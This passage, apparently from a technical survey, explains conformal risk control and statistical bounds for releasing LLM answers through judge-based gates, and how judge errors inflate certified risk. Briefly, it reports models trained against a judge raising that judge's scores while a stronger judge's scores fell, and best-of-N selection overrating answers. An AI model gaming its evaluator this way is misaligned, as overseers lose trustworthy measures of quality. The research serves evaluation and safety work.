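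Bentkus's inequality bounds the same chance by e ≈ 2.72 times the probability of at most ⌈nR̂⌉ failures (nR̂ rounded up) in n independent trials that each fail with probability α. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is the smaller of the Hoeffding and Bentkus bounds. For a pass-fail loss, the factor of e is unnecessary, and the exact binomial probability is the best choice. The p-values for the four thresholds above are exact binomial probabilities.

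The empirical Bernstein bound, which adapts to the variance, comes from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. If σ̂ is the standard deviation of the calibration losses, the risk is at most

R̂ + σ̂ √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

except with probability δ. The last term doesn't depend on the variance and is costly for small samples. With 200 examples it is 0.035, over a third of the target.

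Betting-based bounds avoid that fixed penalty. Suppose a gambler wants to disprove the claim that the risk is at least 0.10. The gambler starts with $1, and each calibration loss ℓ multiplies the money by 1 + ν(0.10 − ℓ), where the stake ν depends only on earlier losses. The money grows when ℓ is below 0.10 and shrinks when ℓ is above it. If the claim is true, the game is fair or unfavorable, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 1 in 10. A gambler who reaches $10 can therefore reject the claim at δ = 0.1.

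The gain is large when losses are steady. If every answer has a loss of 0.05 and the stake is always 1, the money grows by 5% each time and passes $10 after 48 answers, while the simple Hoeffding bound would need 461. The stake has to suit the data. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops strategies that adapt to small variances and lopsided distributions. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of betting.

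The next table gives the highest calibration average that passes a test of one threshold in the running example. The betting figures are approximate because they depend on the order of the losses. They use the stakes that Bates and colleagues recommend, which grow as the observed variance falls.

| Bound | Pass-fail loss | Graded loss with a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, simple | 0.020 (4 failures) | 0.024 |
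| Hoeffding, tighter | 0.055 (11 failures) | 0.058 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.060 (12 failures) | 0.060 |
| Exact binomial | 0.070 (14 failures) | Not valid |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.030 (6 failures) | 0.048 |
| Betting | About 0.05 | About 0.08 |

A judge that returns graded scores can therefore make a guarantee easier to obtain, if its losses cluster. With the betting bound, an average graded loss of 0.08 is low enough for the guarantee, while the average pass-fail loss must be at most 0.07 even with its best bound. The benefit disappears if the developer uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound for both losses.

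In simulations by Bates and colleagues, the betting bound was the tightest for every distribution of graded losses they tried and about as good as Hoeffding–Bentkus for pass-fail losses. They recommend it for all graded losses between 0 and 1. They suggest collecting around 1,000 examples for a target of 0.10, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. Smaller sets still give valid guarantees, but the system will withhold more than it needs to.

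Each method also needs a minimum number of examples, even if the loss on every one is zero. For a target of 0.10, that minimum is 9 for conformal risk control, 22 for the exact binomial test and 116 for the simple Hoeffding bound.

### The least a gate must withhold

A bound cannot fix a system that is wrong too often. Kotte derives the smallest share of questions that any gate must decline to keep the average loss of the answers it releases at or below α. This share is worth calculating before any calibration.

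Let μ be the average loss if the system released everything, and let p be the share of answers it releases. The released answers contribute at most αp to μ. The withheld answers would have had losses of at most 1, so they contribute at most 1 − p. Therefore

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

One of Kotte's systems, a model with 72 billion parameters that extracts names from news stories, had an average loss of 0.24. To meet a target of 0.10, it has to decline at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of inputs. A version with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.42, so it has to decline at least 35.6%.

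If the target instead applies to the average loss over all questions, with withheld answers counted as 0, the released answers can contribute at most α to that average. The minimum is then μ − α, or 14% for the larger model.

A real gate will usually have to withhold more than the minimum, which is reached only if every withheld answer has a loss of 1 and the gate finds those answers without mistakes. Graded losses make the first condition harder to meet, because withholding a mediocre answer removes less loss than withholding a terrible one. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.25, the formula gives a minimum of one third of the answers, but even a perfect gate has to withhold half.

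When losses have a known maximum M below 1, Kotte tightens the formula by replacing 1 − α with M − α. For example, if a judge on a scale from 1 to 5 never gives less than 3, no loss exceeds 0.5. With μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, the minimum then rises from 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% to 0.14/0.40 = 35%.

### Kotte's 716 configurations

Kotte also measured how often these methods succeed. He or she ran six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, which covered extracting names and data fields, question answering and multiple choice. Combining these with up to six confidence scores and four targets from 0.05 to 0.20 gave 716 configurations. Each used 60% of the examples for calibration and the rest for testing.

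Kotte's procedure is a form of Learn then Test, though Kotte calls it conformal risk control. It scans up to 200 thresholds from the strictest down, tests the average loss among released answers at δ = 0.1, and stops at the first failure. A configuration counts as certified if at least one threshold passes.

| Bound | Certified configurations | Share of 716 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 7.1% |
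| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 10.1% |
| Betting | 80 | 11.2% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 94 | 13.1% |

The guarantees held up well when the test data came from the same source. None of the configurations certified by the first three bounds exceeded its target on the test data. Over five different random splits, 1 of the 409 configurations certified by betting exceeded its target, as did 6 of the 479 certified by Hoeffding–Bentkus. Both counts are far lower than δ allows.

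Hoeffding–Bentkus did better than betting here, whereas Bates and colleagues found the reverse for graded losses. Half of the datasets have pass-fail losses, which suit Hoeffding–Bentkus, and Kotte's betting test is unusually cautious because it runs the bets in 22 different orders and keeps the worst result. Kotte's Hoeffding margin is slightly wider than necessary because it uses ln(2/δ) where ln(1/δ) would be enough, so the count of 51 is a little low.

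The choice of bound mattered most with little data. With only 10% of the examples used for calibration, the betting bound certified 4.2% of configurations, empirical Bernstein 1.9% and Hoeffding's 1.1%. The order changed with looser targets. At a target of 0.30, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and empirical Bernstein 35. Looser targets admit configurations with higher average losses, which can also have larger variances. Empirical Bernstein has less advantage when the variance is larger, and its fixed extra term then outweighs that advantage.

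Most configurations failed under every bound because the systems made too many mistakes. Field extraction had an average loss of 0.033 and was easy to certify, while one question-answering dataset had an average loss of 0.80 and was never certified, even at a target of 0.20. Configurations with a variance below 0.1 accounted for 72 of the betting bound's 80 successes. Variance alone doesn't explain this, because a loss between 0 and 1 with a variance of 0.1 or more must have an average of at least 0.11, so the high-variance configurations also had high losses.

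Kotte computes losses from exact match and F1, not from a judge's grades. The formula for the minimum and the theorems behind the bounds apply to any numbers between 0 and 1, so they also hold for judged losses. The success rates don't carry over, because they depend on the average loss, its variance and how well the confidence score identifies bad answers. Agreement among repeated answers was the best confidence score on seven of the eight datasets. None of these experiments tests the separate problem of a judge's own errors.

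### When calibration data stop matching

Kotte then calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for instance from news stories to social media posts. The system missed the target of 0.10 on released answers in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two it released almost nothing. Every new dataset had an average loss of at least 0.40, so a gate would have needed to decline at least a third of inputs to meet the target.

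A rule that adjusted the threshold after each answer also failed in 14 transfers. But the rule as printed lowers the threshold after bad answers, which would release more bad answers, so the result is weak evidence about adaptive methods in general. Another method had no violations in the 16 transfers. It keeps checking the true losses of all answers, including withheld ones, and releases an answer only at a threshold it can still certify. Labeling every answer would be too expensive for most developers.

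Smaller changes can also break a guarantee, and it can be hard to predict which ones will. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold calibrated with one prompt gave a risk of 0.203, against a target of 0.10, when the prompt was changed to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Recalibrating with the new prompt reduced the risk to 0.067, but the system then answered fewer questions. Switching to more formal wording kept the risk below the target, at 0.078.

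The direction of a change between calibration and test data also matters. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) calibrated a system on arithmetic and used it on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The risk was 14.8% against a target of 5%. Calibrating on the word problems and testing on arithmetic gave a risk of 5.1%, although no theorem guaranteed that result.

A small change in the mix of questions has a limited effect. If 95% of future questions resemble the calibration set and the system fails on all the rest, the expected loss can't exceed 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.145. When only the mix has changed and the developer knows by how much, reweighting can restore the guarantee. Suppose lawyers asked 10% of the calibration questions but will ask 30% of future ones. Each lawyer's question gets a weight of 0.30/0.10 = 3, and every other question gets 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78.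 In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays at or below α if the rule uses these weights and counts the new question, with its own weight, as having the worst possible loss. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the weighting of calibration examples to other departures from exchangeability.

A developer may need only recent data to handle gradual change. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) tested thresholds for limiting toxic text while the mix of prompts drifted. After the shift, a fixed threshold had a violation rate of 0.144, compared with 0.090 to 0.097 for several methods that kept updating. The paper's own weighting scheme did no better than a simpler method that used a longer window of recent examples.

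A developer who monitors only the questions can miss some failures. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes cases in which the prompts stay the same but the answering system changes its style, so a given judge score no longer corresponds to the same quality. Replacing the answering model therefore requires new calibration answers, with new human grades for some of them, even if users' questions don't change.

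## The judge as the loss and the judge as the gate

When a judge gives the reply about the seasons a 7, a developer can use that grade as a loss of 0.3 in the calibration set or as the score that a gate compares with λ before a user receives the reply. People easily confuse these roles because the same prompt can serve both, but the judge has to meet different requirements in each.

### What each role demands

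The guarantee covers the average loss, so the loss has to measure the right thing on the right scale. If a judge grades every answer one point too high out of ten, the measured risk will be up to 0.1 too low. However, the developer needs losses only for calibration, which leaves time for people to grade the answers or for a judge to compare them with references.

A gate only needs to put answers in a useful order, because adding a point to every score raises the threshold by a point and releases the same answers. The risk-control guarantee holds even when the order is useless. Suppose a model's answers have an average loss of 0.22 and the gate scores them at random. If withheld answers count as zero loss, releasing 45% of the answers brings the average over all questions down to 0.45 × 0.22 = 0.099, which is within a target of 0.10. The released answers still have an average loss of 0.22,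 and 55% of the questions go unanswered. A gate also has to score answers to new questions, for which nobody has written a reference.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses a language model's ratings as a gate for individual claims. The model rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 1, and a filter removes claims with low ratings. Inaccurate ratings don't invalidate the guarantee, but they affect how much the filter removes. The ratings bunch at a few values, so a program shifts each one by a random amount of up to 0.01, which allows a threshold to separate claims that had the same rating.

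### A release gate times a severity

Pang and colleagues write the two roles as separate factors. The loss for an answer y at threshold λ is

L(y, λ) = a(y, λ) × m(y),

where a is 1 if the answer's gate score is at least λ and 0 otherwise, and m is the answer's severity, a number from 0 to 1. A released answer therefore has a loss equal to its severity.

In the main experiments, the severity is one minus the highest BERTScore between the head of the answer and any of the reference paraphrases, so it does not come from the judge. Pang and colleagues compare two gate scores, one of which is the judge's grade divided by 100.

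The other gate score measures how well an answer agrees with the model's other answers to the same question. A program turns each of the n answers into a vector of length 1 and computes

E(i) = √( (1/n) Σⱼ cos² θᵢⱼ ),

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the vectors for answers i and j. If three of four answers have the same vector and the fourth is at right angles to them, the three score √(3/4) = 0.87 and the fourth scores √(1/4) = 0.5. This embedding-based gate needs neither a judge nor a reference. Its weakness is that a mistake the model makes every time gets a perfect score.

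In these experiments, the judge's prompt included the references. In use, the judge would have no reference for a new question and would have to rely on its own knowledge, which would change its scores. A developer who wants to use a judge as a gate should therefore calibrate the threshold on scores the judge gave without references.

### Calibrating in batches

Pang and colleagues also adapt conformal risk control to work with G batches of answers instead of single answers. Their first variant, BB-CRC, draws K answers at random from each batch, with replacement, and averages their losses. The second, RBWA-CRC, averages all the losses in a batch using random weights that add up to 1. If L_g(λ) is the average for batch g, both variants choose the smallest λ for which

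(1/(G + 1)) Σ L_g(λ) + 1/(G + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new answer is then at most α, as in the original method.

The aim is to save model calls and make the threshold more stable, but with few batches the last term lowers the allowed average loss, because it assigns the worst possible loss to a whole unseen batch. With 200 calibration answers in 20 batches and α = 0.10, the average loss can be at most 0.055, compared with 0.0955 when each answer counts separately. With nine batches, the average would have to be 0. Resampling doesn't make up for this, because the plain average of a batch already uses every loss in it.

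In tests, BB-CRC had the same measured risk as ordinary conformal risk control at all five targets. At α = 0.15, both had a risk of 0.039, far below the target. RBWA-CRC came much closer to the target, at 0.138, and its thresholds varied about half as much as those of the ordinary method. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the random weights, which smooth out jumps in the average loss.

The paper's gate releases answers that score exactly at the threshold λ, which violates the theorem's right-continuity condition. This matters more when a judge assigns the scores, because many bad answers can score exactly λ.

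### Results for the two gates

The experiments covered six combinations of model and question-answering data, with 40 or 60 questions in each and 16 to 150 answers per question. Between 25% and 40% of the answers were noise inserted by the researchers, such as gibberish, floods of emoji and fabricated citations. The percentages in the table show how much lower the average severity was among released answers than withheld ones.

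| Target α | Fixed judge threshold | Calibrated judge gate | Calibrated embedding gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.8% | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| 0.05 | 9.7% | 78.3% | 96.7% |
| 0.10 | 8.9% | 65.3% | 93.6% |
| 0.15 | 9.1% | 55.0% | 89.4% |
| 0.20 | 9.0% | 46.5% | 86.0% |

The fixed thresholds were 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. They are listed beside the targets only for comparison and have no guarantee. The fixed and calibrated judge gates use the same scores, so calibration improved the choice of threshold but not the judge's ordering of answers. A fixed threshold at the same value would have released the same answers.

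The embedding gate's large advantage fits Kotte's finding that agreement among repeated answers was usually the best confidence score. But 86.0% probably overstates what the gate would achieve in ordinary use. Inserted gibberish is easy to reject because it resembles no other answer, and rejecting it raises the severity of the withheld group. The averages also leave out every case where a gate released everything or nothing. The embedding gate and BERTScore both measure text similarity, so they may favor the same conventional phrasing whether or not it is correct.

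### How bad the released answers can be

With the judge gate and a target of 0.10, the released answers in these experiments had an average severity of 0.314. With a target of 0.20, it was 0.485. Neither figure contradicts the theorem, which limits the average of gate times severity over all answers, including the withheld ones that count as 0. If p is the share of answers that the system releases, then

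p × (average severity of released answers) ≤ α,

so the released answers can have an average severity of up to α/p. If α = 0.10 and the system releases a fifth of its answers, their average severity may be as high as 0.5. If it releases a tenth, the limit is 1, which is no limit at all.

Averaging the loss over all questions gives a joint risk, because a loss requires an answer to be both bad and released. Averaging over released answers alone gives a conditional risk. Joint risk suits an operator who wants to limit the total harm per thousand questions and has somewhere to send questions whose answers are withheld. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) controls joint risk for a model that solves reasoning problems. With 300 calibration problems and α = 0.065, at most 18 wrong calibration answers may pass the gate, and the chance that the next problem's answer is wrong and passes is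 at most 19/301, or 6.31%. This bound holds however weak the solver is, because a weak solver can submit fewer answers.

Joint risks can also be added across stages, which helps when a system tries a cheap model first and passes hard questions to a more expensive one. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) uses this to divide one risk budget among the stages. If wrong answers accepted from the first model make up 2% of all questions and those from the second make up 3%, the total is 5%. Conditional error rates can't be added because each is a share of a different set of answers.

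A user who receives an answer cares about conditional risk. Kotte controls it for released answers, and Badshah and colleagues do so for a judge's own verdicts. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to rewrite a limit on conditional risk as a limit on an ordinary average. For pass-fail losses, each released answer counts as 1 − α if it is wrong and −α if it is right, and each withheld answer counts as 0. The conditional risk is at most α exactly when the average of these values is at most 0. With α = 0.10, nine right answers offset one wrong one.

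These numbers can rise or fall as the gate becomes less strict, so the usual proof of conformal risk control doesn't apply. An earlier method, LEC, nevertheless chose the least strict threshold at which the calibration total was at most −1. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, from August 2026, describes LEC as less conservative than methods based on confidence bounds. Wang and colleagues then constructed a case with independent data in which LEC exceeds its target.

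Their repair starts from a safe threshold, which the developer certifies on separate data, and loosens it only slightly. How far it can be loosened depends on its margin, which is the share of answers it releases times the gap between α and the error rate among those answers. Suppose it releases half of the answers, 4% of them wrong, and α is 0.10. The margin is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. With 1,000 further calibration answers, the new threshold can release up to 33 more of them, few enough that the guarantee would hold even if every added answer were wrong. If the safe threshold instead released only 5% of answers, all of them right, the margin would be 0.005 and the rule could not loosen it at all. On three question-answering datasets, the method released usefully more answers when the margin was large but was very conservative when it was small.

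A system can also mix conditional and joint risk. *IntroConformal* (2026) removes doubtful claims from answers about images, and its loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. Within an answer, this loss is conditional, because if one of four claims is false, removing a true claim raises the loss from 1/4 to 1/3. But an answer with no claims left has a loss of 0 and still counts in the average, so the average over answers is a joint risk.

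### Choosing a prompt by its worst answers

The distinction between the judge as the loss and the judge as the gate disappears when a system releases every answer and the developer is choosing something other than a gate. Zollo and colleagues introduced this kind of selection for prompts in 2023. For average losses, their method, Prompt Risk Control, uses Learn then Test, so the developer can pick the most helpful of the prompts that pass the test.

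The average loss can be low even when a few answers are terrible, so the method also limits other properties of the losses. Suppose ten answers have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which gives a mean of 0.2.

- **Value at risk (VaR)** at level β is the smallest number that at least a share β of the losses don't exceed. At β = 0.8 it is 0.2, and it would stay at 0.2 if the 0.6 rose to 1.
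- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** at level β is the average of the worst 1 − β of the losses. At β = 0.8 it is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8.
- **The Gini coefficient** measures how unevenly the losses fall. It is 0.73 here and would be 0 if all ten were equal, even if they all equaled 1.

To bound VaR and CVaR, a program computes an upper limit for every percentile of the losses at once. The simplest version moves each percentile up by √(ln(2/δ)/2n). With 1,000 losses and δ = 0.05, this is 4.3 percentage points, so the 943rd smallest loss is an upper limit for the 90th percentile. Above about the 95.7th percentile, the shift goes past the largest observed loss, so the limit is the largest possible loss, 1. Other bounds, such as Berk–Jones, are tighter near the lowest and highest percentiles. Because all the limits hold at once, the developer can calculate several tail measures from them without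 further correction.

In the main experiment, Zollo and colleagues used 3,500 validation examples to choose among 20 prompts for a chatbot. They required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score of at most 0.05. The scores came from Detoxify, a model trained to recognize toxic text. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke this limit on test data. With that prompt, the chatbot suggested a bomb when a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster. Among the prompts that passed on the validation data, the most helpful one also met the limit on test data, and with it the chatbot refused the same request.

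A second experiment moved from ordinary questions to deliberately hostile ones that had no toxicity scores. The upper bound on median toxicity from the ordinary questions was 0.00078, below the true value of 0.00083. Correcting for the change in questions raised the bound to 0.01541, which was valid but about 19 times the true value. In a test on summaries of patients' questions, limiting the Gini coefficient to 0.33 made quality more even but lowered average quality.

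In another test, on programming, the loss came from running the code. Zollo and colleagues note that the guarantee is only useful if the loss, whatever its source, measures quality accurately. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the judge's own prompt. The judge blocks attacks on another model, and Jawad, Landeau and colleagues look for the prompt that lets through the most harmless requests while keeping the share of missed attacks below α. The loss is a missed attack, so the judge is the system under control and doesn't grade itself. One of their procedures also rewrites prompts in response to difficult examples, which helped most when no prompt on a fixed list was both safe and useful.

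### Human losses with a machine filter

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes the loss from human ratings and uses machine scores as the gate. For each calibration prompt, a language model writes several candidate responses. People rate how harmful each response is, and a cheap model scores the same responses. The system keeps the candidates whose machine score is below λ, so a lower λ is stricter here.

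The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the candidates that remain, or 0 if none remain. Raising λ can only add candidates, so it never lowers the loss. The developer chooses λ the same way as for risk-controlling prediction sets, but uses an upper bound on the chosen tail measure. The system can return any remaining candidate because the loss reflects the worst one. The guarantee doesn't require the machine's scores to agree with people's ratings.

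Poor agreement instead increases the number of responses the system must generate. If half of all responses to a prompt pass the filter, the system needs two attempts on average to find one, and if 5% pass, it needs 20. Chen and colleagues suggest sampling until a response passes, but calibration uses a limited number of candidates and counts a prompt as harmless if none of them pass. To keep the guarantee, the system should stop after the same number of candidates and decline to answer if none has passed.

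The experiments used 10,000 prompts designed to test for toxicity, and Llama 2 7B generated up to 32 candidate responses to each. The original Detoxify model scored the responses in place of human raters, and versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data served as the filter. Their scores had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the original's. The tail measures stayed within their targets on new prompts at every level of agreement, and the number of attempts fell as agreement improved. Two of the three bounds are valid for any sample size. The third, based on a bell-curve approximation, required the fewest attempts, but its guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples.

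This guarantee is joint, since a declined prompt counts as 0, but limiting CVaR constrains the released answers more than limiting the mean does. CVaR at β = 0.8 is the average loss over the worst fifth of all prompts. If the system answers at least a fifth of all prompts, the average loss of its answers can't exceed the CVaR. In the earlier example, where a limit on the mean allowed the answers an average loss of 0.5, a CVaR limit of 0.10 would keep that average at or below 0.10.

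### When a judge's grade is the loss

Systems from 2026 that use a judge's grade as the calibrated loss are hard to find. Pang and colleagues list this only as an option. It is an obvious option for developers with long free-form answers, because human grades are expensive and BERTScore measures correctness only crudely.

Using the same grade for the loss and the gate would make calibration pointless. If the gate releases only answers that score at least 9 out of 10, every released answer has a judged loss of at most 0.1, regardless of the calibration data. If the judge wrongly gives an answer a 10, that answer passes the gate and enters the calibration set with a loss of 0, so the measured risk never includes the judge's error.

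It is better to grade each calibration answer twice. A judge with a reference answer supplies the loss, and a judge without one supplies the gate score, as it would in deployment. The calibration data can then reveal bad answers that pass the gate, if the reference is correct and the first judge follows it. The two judges should preferably come from different model families, because a mistake they both make would still go unnoticed.

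## What a guarantee is worth when the judge is wrong

If a judge supplies the calibration losses, risk control limits the average loss computed from the judge's grades. The average loss computed from human grades can be higher, and grading more answers with the same judge doesn't show how much higher.

### The gap between human and judged risk

Suppose a developer has already chosen a threshold. For each future input, let ℓ_J be the judged loss of what the system does and ℓ_H the human loss, with both equal to 0 if the system withholds its answer. Then

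ℓ_H = ℓ_J + (ℓ_H − ℓ_J).

Averaging over all future inputs turns ℓ_H into the human risk and ℓ_J into the judged risk. Risk control keeps the judged risk at or below α, so

human risk ≤ α + average of (ℓ_H − ℓ_J).

The last term is the gap. For the guarantees with a δ, the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and for conformal risk control it holds on average over calibration sets. The inequality holds for any judge, but it bounds human risk only if the developer knows something about the gap.

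With a pass-fail loss, the gap is the share of inputs where the system releases a wrong answer that the judge accepts, minus the share where it releases a correct answer that the judge rejects. In the earlier table of 100 answers, the judge accepted 10 wrong answers and rejected 5 correct ones, so the gap was 0.05. With that gap, a system with a judged risk of 0.15 has a human risk of 0.20.

### Why selection widens the gap

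The gap depends on which answers the system releases, so it can grow after the developer has measured it. Suppose the system in that example also uses the judge as its gate. It then withholds the 5 correct answers whose rejection had partly offset the judge's leniency, but still releases the 10 wrong answers that the judge accepts. The human loss falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but the judged loss falls from 0.15 to 0, so the gap doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

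Something similar happens when a system writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of K candidates has standard deviation s, the judge's errors have standard deviation e, and both are independent and normally distributed. Let σ² = s² + e², and let κ be the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. On average, the winner's score is κσ above the average candidate's. Of this lead, κs²/σ is real and κe²/σ is overrating. If s and e are both one point out of ten, the winner among four is on average 0.73 points better than the average candidate and overrated by the same amount. For 16 candidates, both figures are 1.25, so overrating adds 0.125 to the gap on a loss from 0 to 1.

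Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use this formula for errors that come from testing on few questions. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a small, fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. The tasks had known answers, so no judge was involved. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Fresh questions can't remove a judge's errors, because the judge will overrate the same kinds of answers again.

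Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how large that remaining error can be. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them without references, while hidden tests showed which programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points above the true rate. When the judge picked the best of 16, this gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger judge from the same family still had a gap of 37.8 points. Zhou also notes that the gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a system that is right 95% of the time has a gap of at most 5 points.

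Selection doesn't always work this badly. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges picked the best of several responses, and an independent model graded their choices. The chosen responses beat a single response by an average of 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 points with 40. The independent grader may share some of the judges' errors, but that would not easily explain gains in all 32 settings. Real quality and overrating can both rise, as in the formula.

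A judge's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it picks the best response. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across 5,000 prompts, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from the judge giving higher scores on prompts that tended to get good responses. When the judge chose among four responses, it achieved only 21% of the improvement possible with perfect choices. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) similarly finds that judges of research agents are less accurate when they must pick the one sound result among several flawed ones than when they compare a single pair. Part of that drop is expected, because random guessing is right half the time with two candidates and at most a fifth of the time with five or more.

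Training a model against a judge can widen the gap. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's scores from its training judge could rise while the scores a stronger judge gave it fell. They also found that judges trained to reason did not reliably prevent this.

### Correcting pass-fail verdicts

A small set of human grades can be used to correct the average of the judge's verdicts on a much larger set of answers. The classic method for pass-fail verdicts dates from 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used it to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect screening test.

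Let θ be the true share of correct answers and p the share that the judge accepts. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The accepted answers are correct ones that the judge recognized and wrong ones that it missed, so

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

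θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 accepts 80% of answers. The corrected accuracy is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.50/0.65 = 76.9%. At that accuracy, 769 of 1,000 answers are correct and 231 are wrong. The judge accepts 731 of the correct answers and 69 of the wrong ones, for a total of 800, or 80%. The human loss is 0.231, compared with a judged loss of 0.20.

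By the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, this judge overestimates the accuracy of systems whose true accuracy is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) = 85.7% and underestimates the accuracy of better ones.

Error rates measured on all answers don't apply to answers the judge has selected. If this judge also serves as the gate, it accepts every released answer, so p = 1 and the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 0.70/0.65 = 108%. The true accuracy is 731/800, or 91%. People need to grade a sample of the released answers to estimate it.

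### Correcting graded losses

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, works for any numerical loss. The judge grades N answers, and both people and the judge grade m others. The estimate of human risk is the average judged loss plus the average difference between human and judged losses:

(1/N) Σ ℓ_J + (1/m) Σ (ℓ_H − ℓ_J).

Suppose the judge's losses average 0.08 over 5,000 answers, and people's losses average 0.03 higher than the judge's on another 200. The estimate of the average loss people would assign is then 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that both samples come from the same source. A constant error in the judge's losses cancels out because it shifts the judge's average and the difference between people and the judge by the same amount in opposite directions.

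The variance of the estimate is σ_J²/N + σ_D²/m, where σ_J² is the variance of the judged losses and σ_D² is the variance of the differences. With human grades alone it would be σ_H²/m, where σ_H² is the variance of the human losses. A large N makes the first term negligible, so the judge helps if its differences from people vary less than people's losses do. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight w:

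(1/m) Σ ℓ_H + w × (judge's average on the N answers − judge's average on the m answers).

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 uses only the human grades. PPI++ uses the weight that minimizes the variance, so with enough data it is never less precise than the human grades alone.

The next table applies the standard variance formulas to the judge above, assuming 200 randomly chosen answers with human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge.

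| Method | 95% margin for accuracy | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.8 points | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.2 points | About 175 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 points | About 330 |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 points | About 375 |

In this case, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the correction is more precise. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. With both at 90%, the correction helps if the system's accuracy is between about 17% and 83%, and this range widens as the judge improves. The paper tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

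*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that no standard method can beat PPI++ for pass-fail verdicts. For graded losses, replacing each of the judge's grades with the average human loss for that grade can be better, because the relation between grade and human loss may not be a straight line.

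The tests used 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, with a tenth of the votes serving as labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original method and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. In some comparisons, intervals from the uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. But the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give a narrower interval, about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so even PPI++ apparently gained nothing from these judges, which were not much better than guessing.

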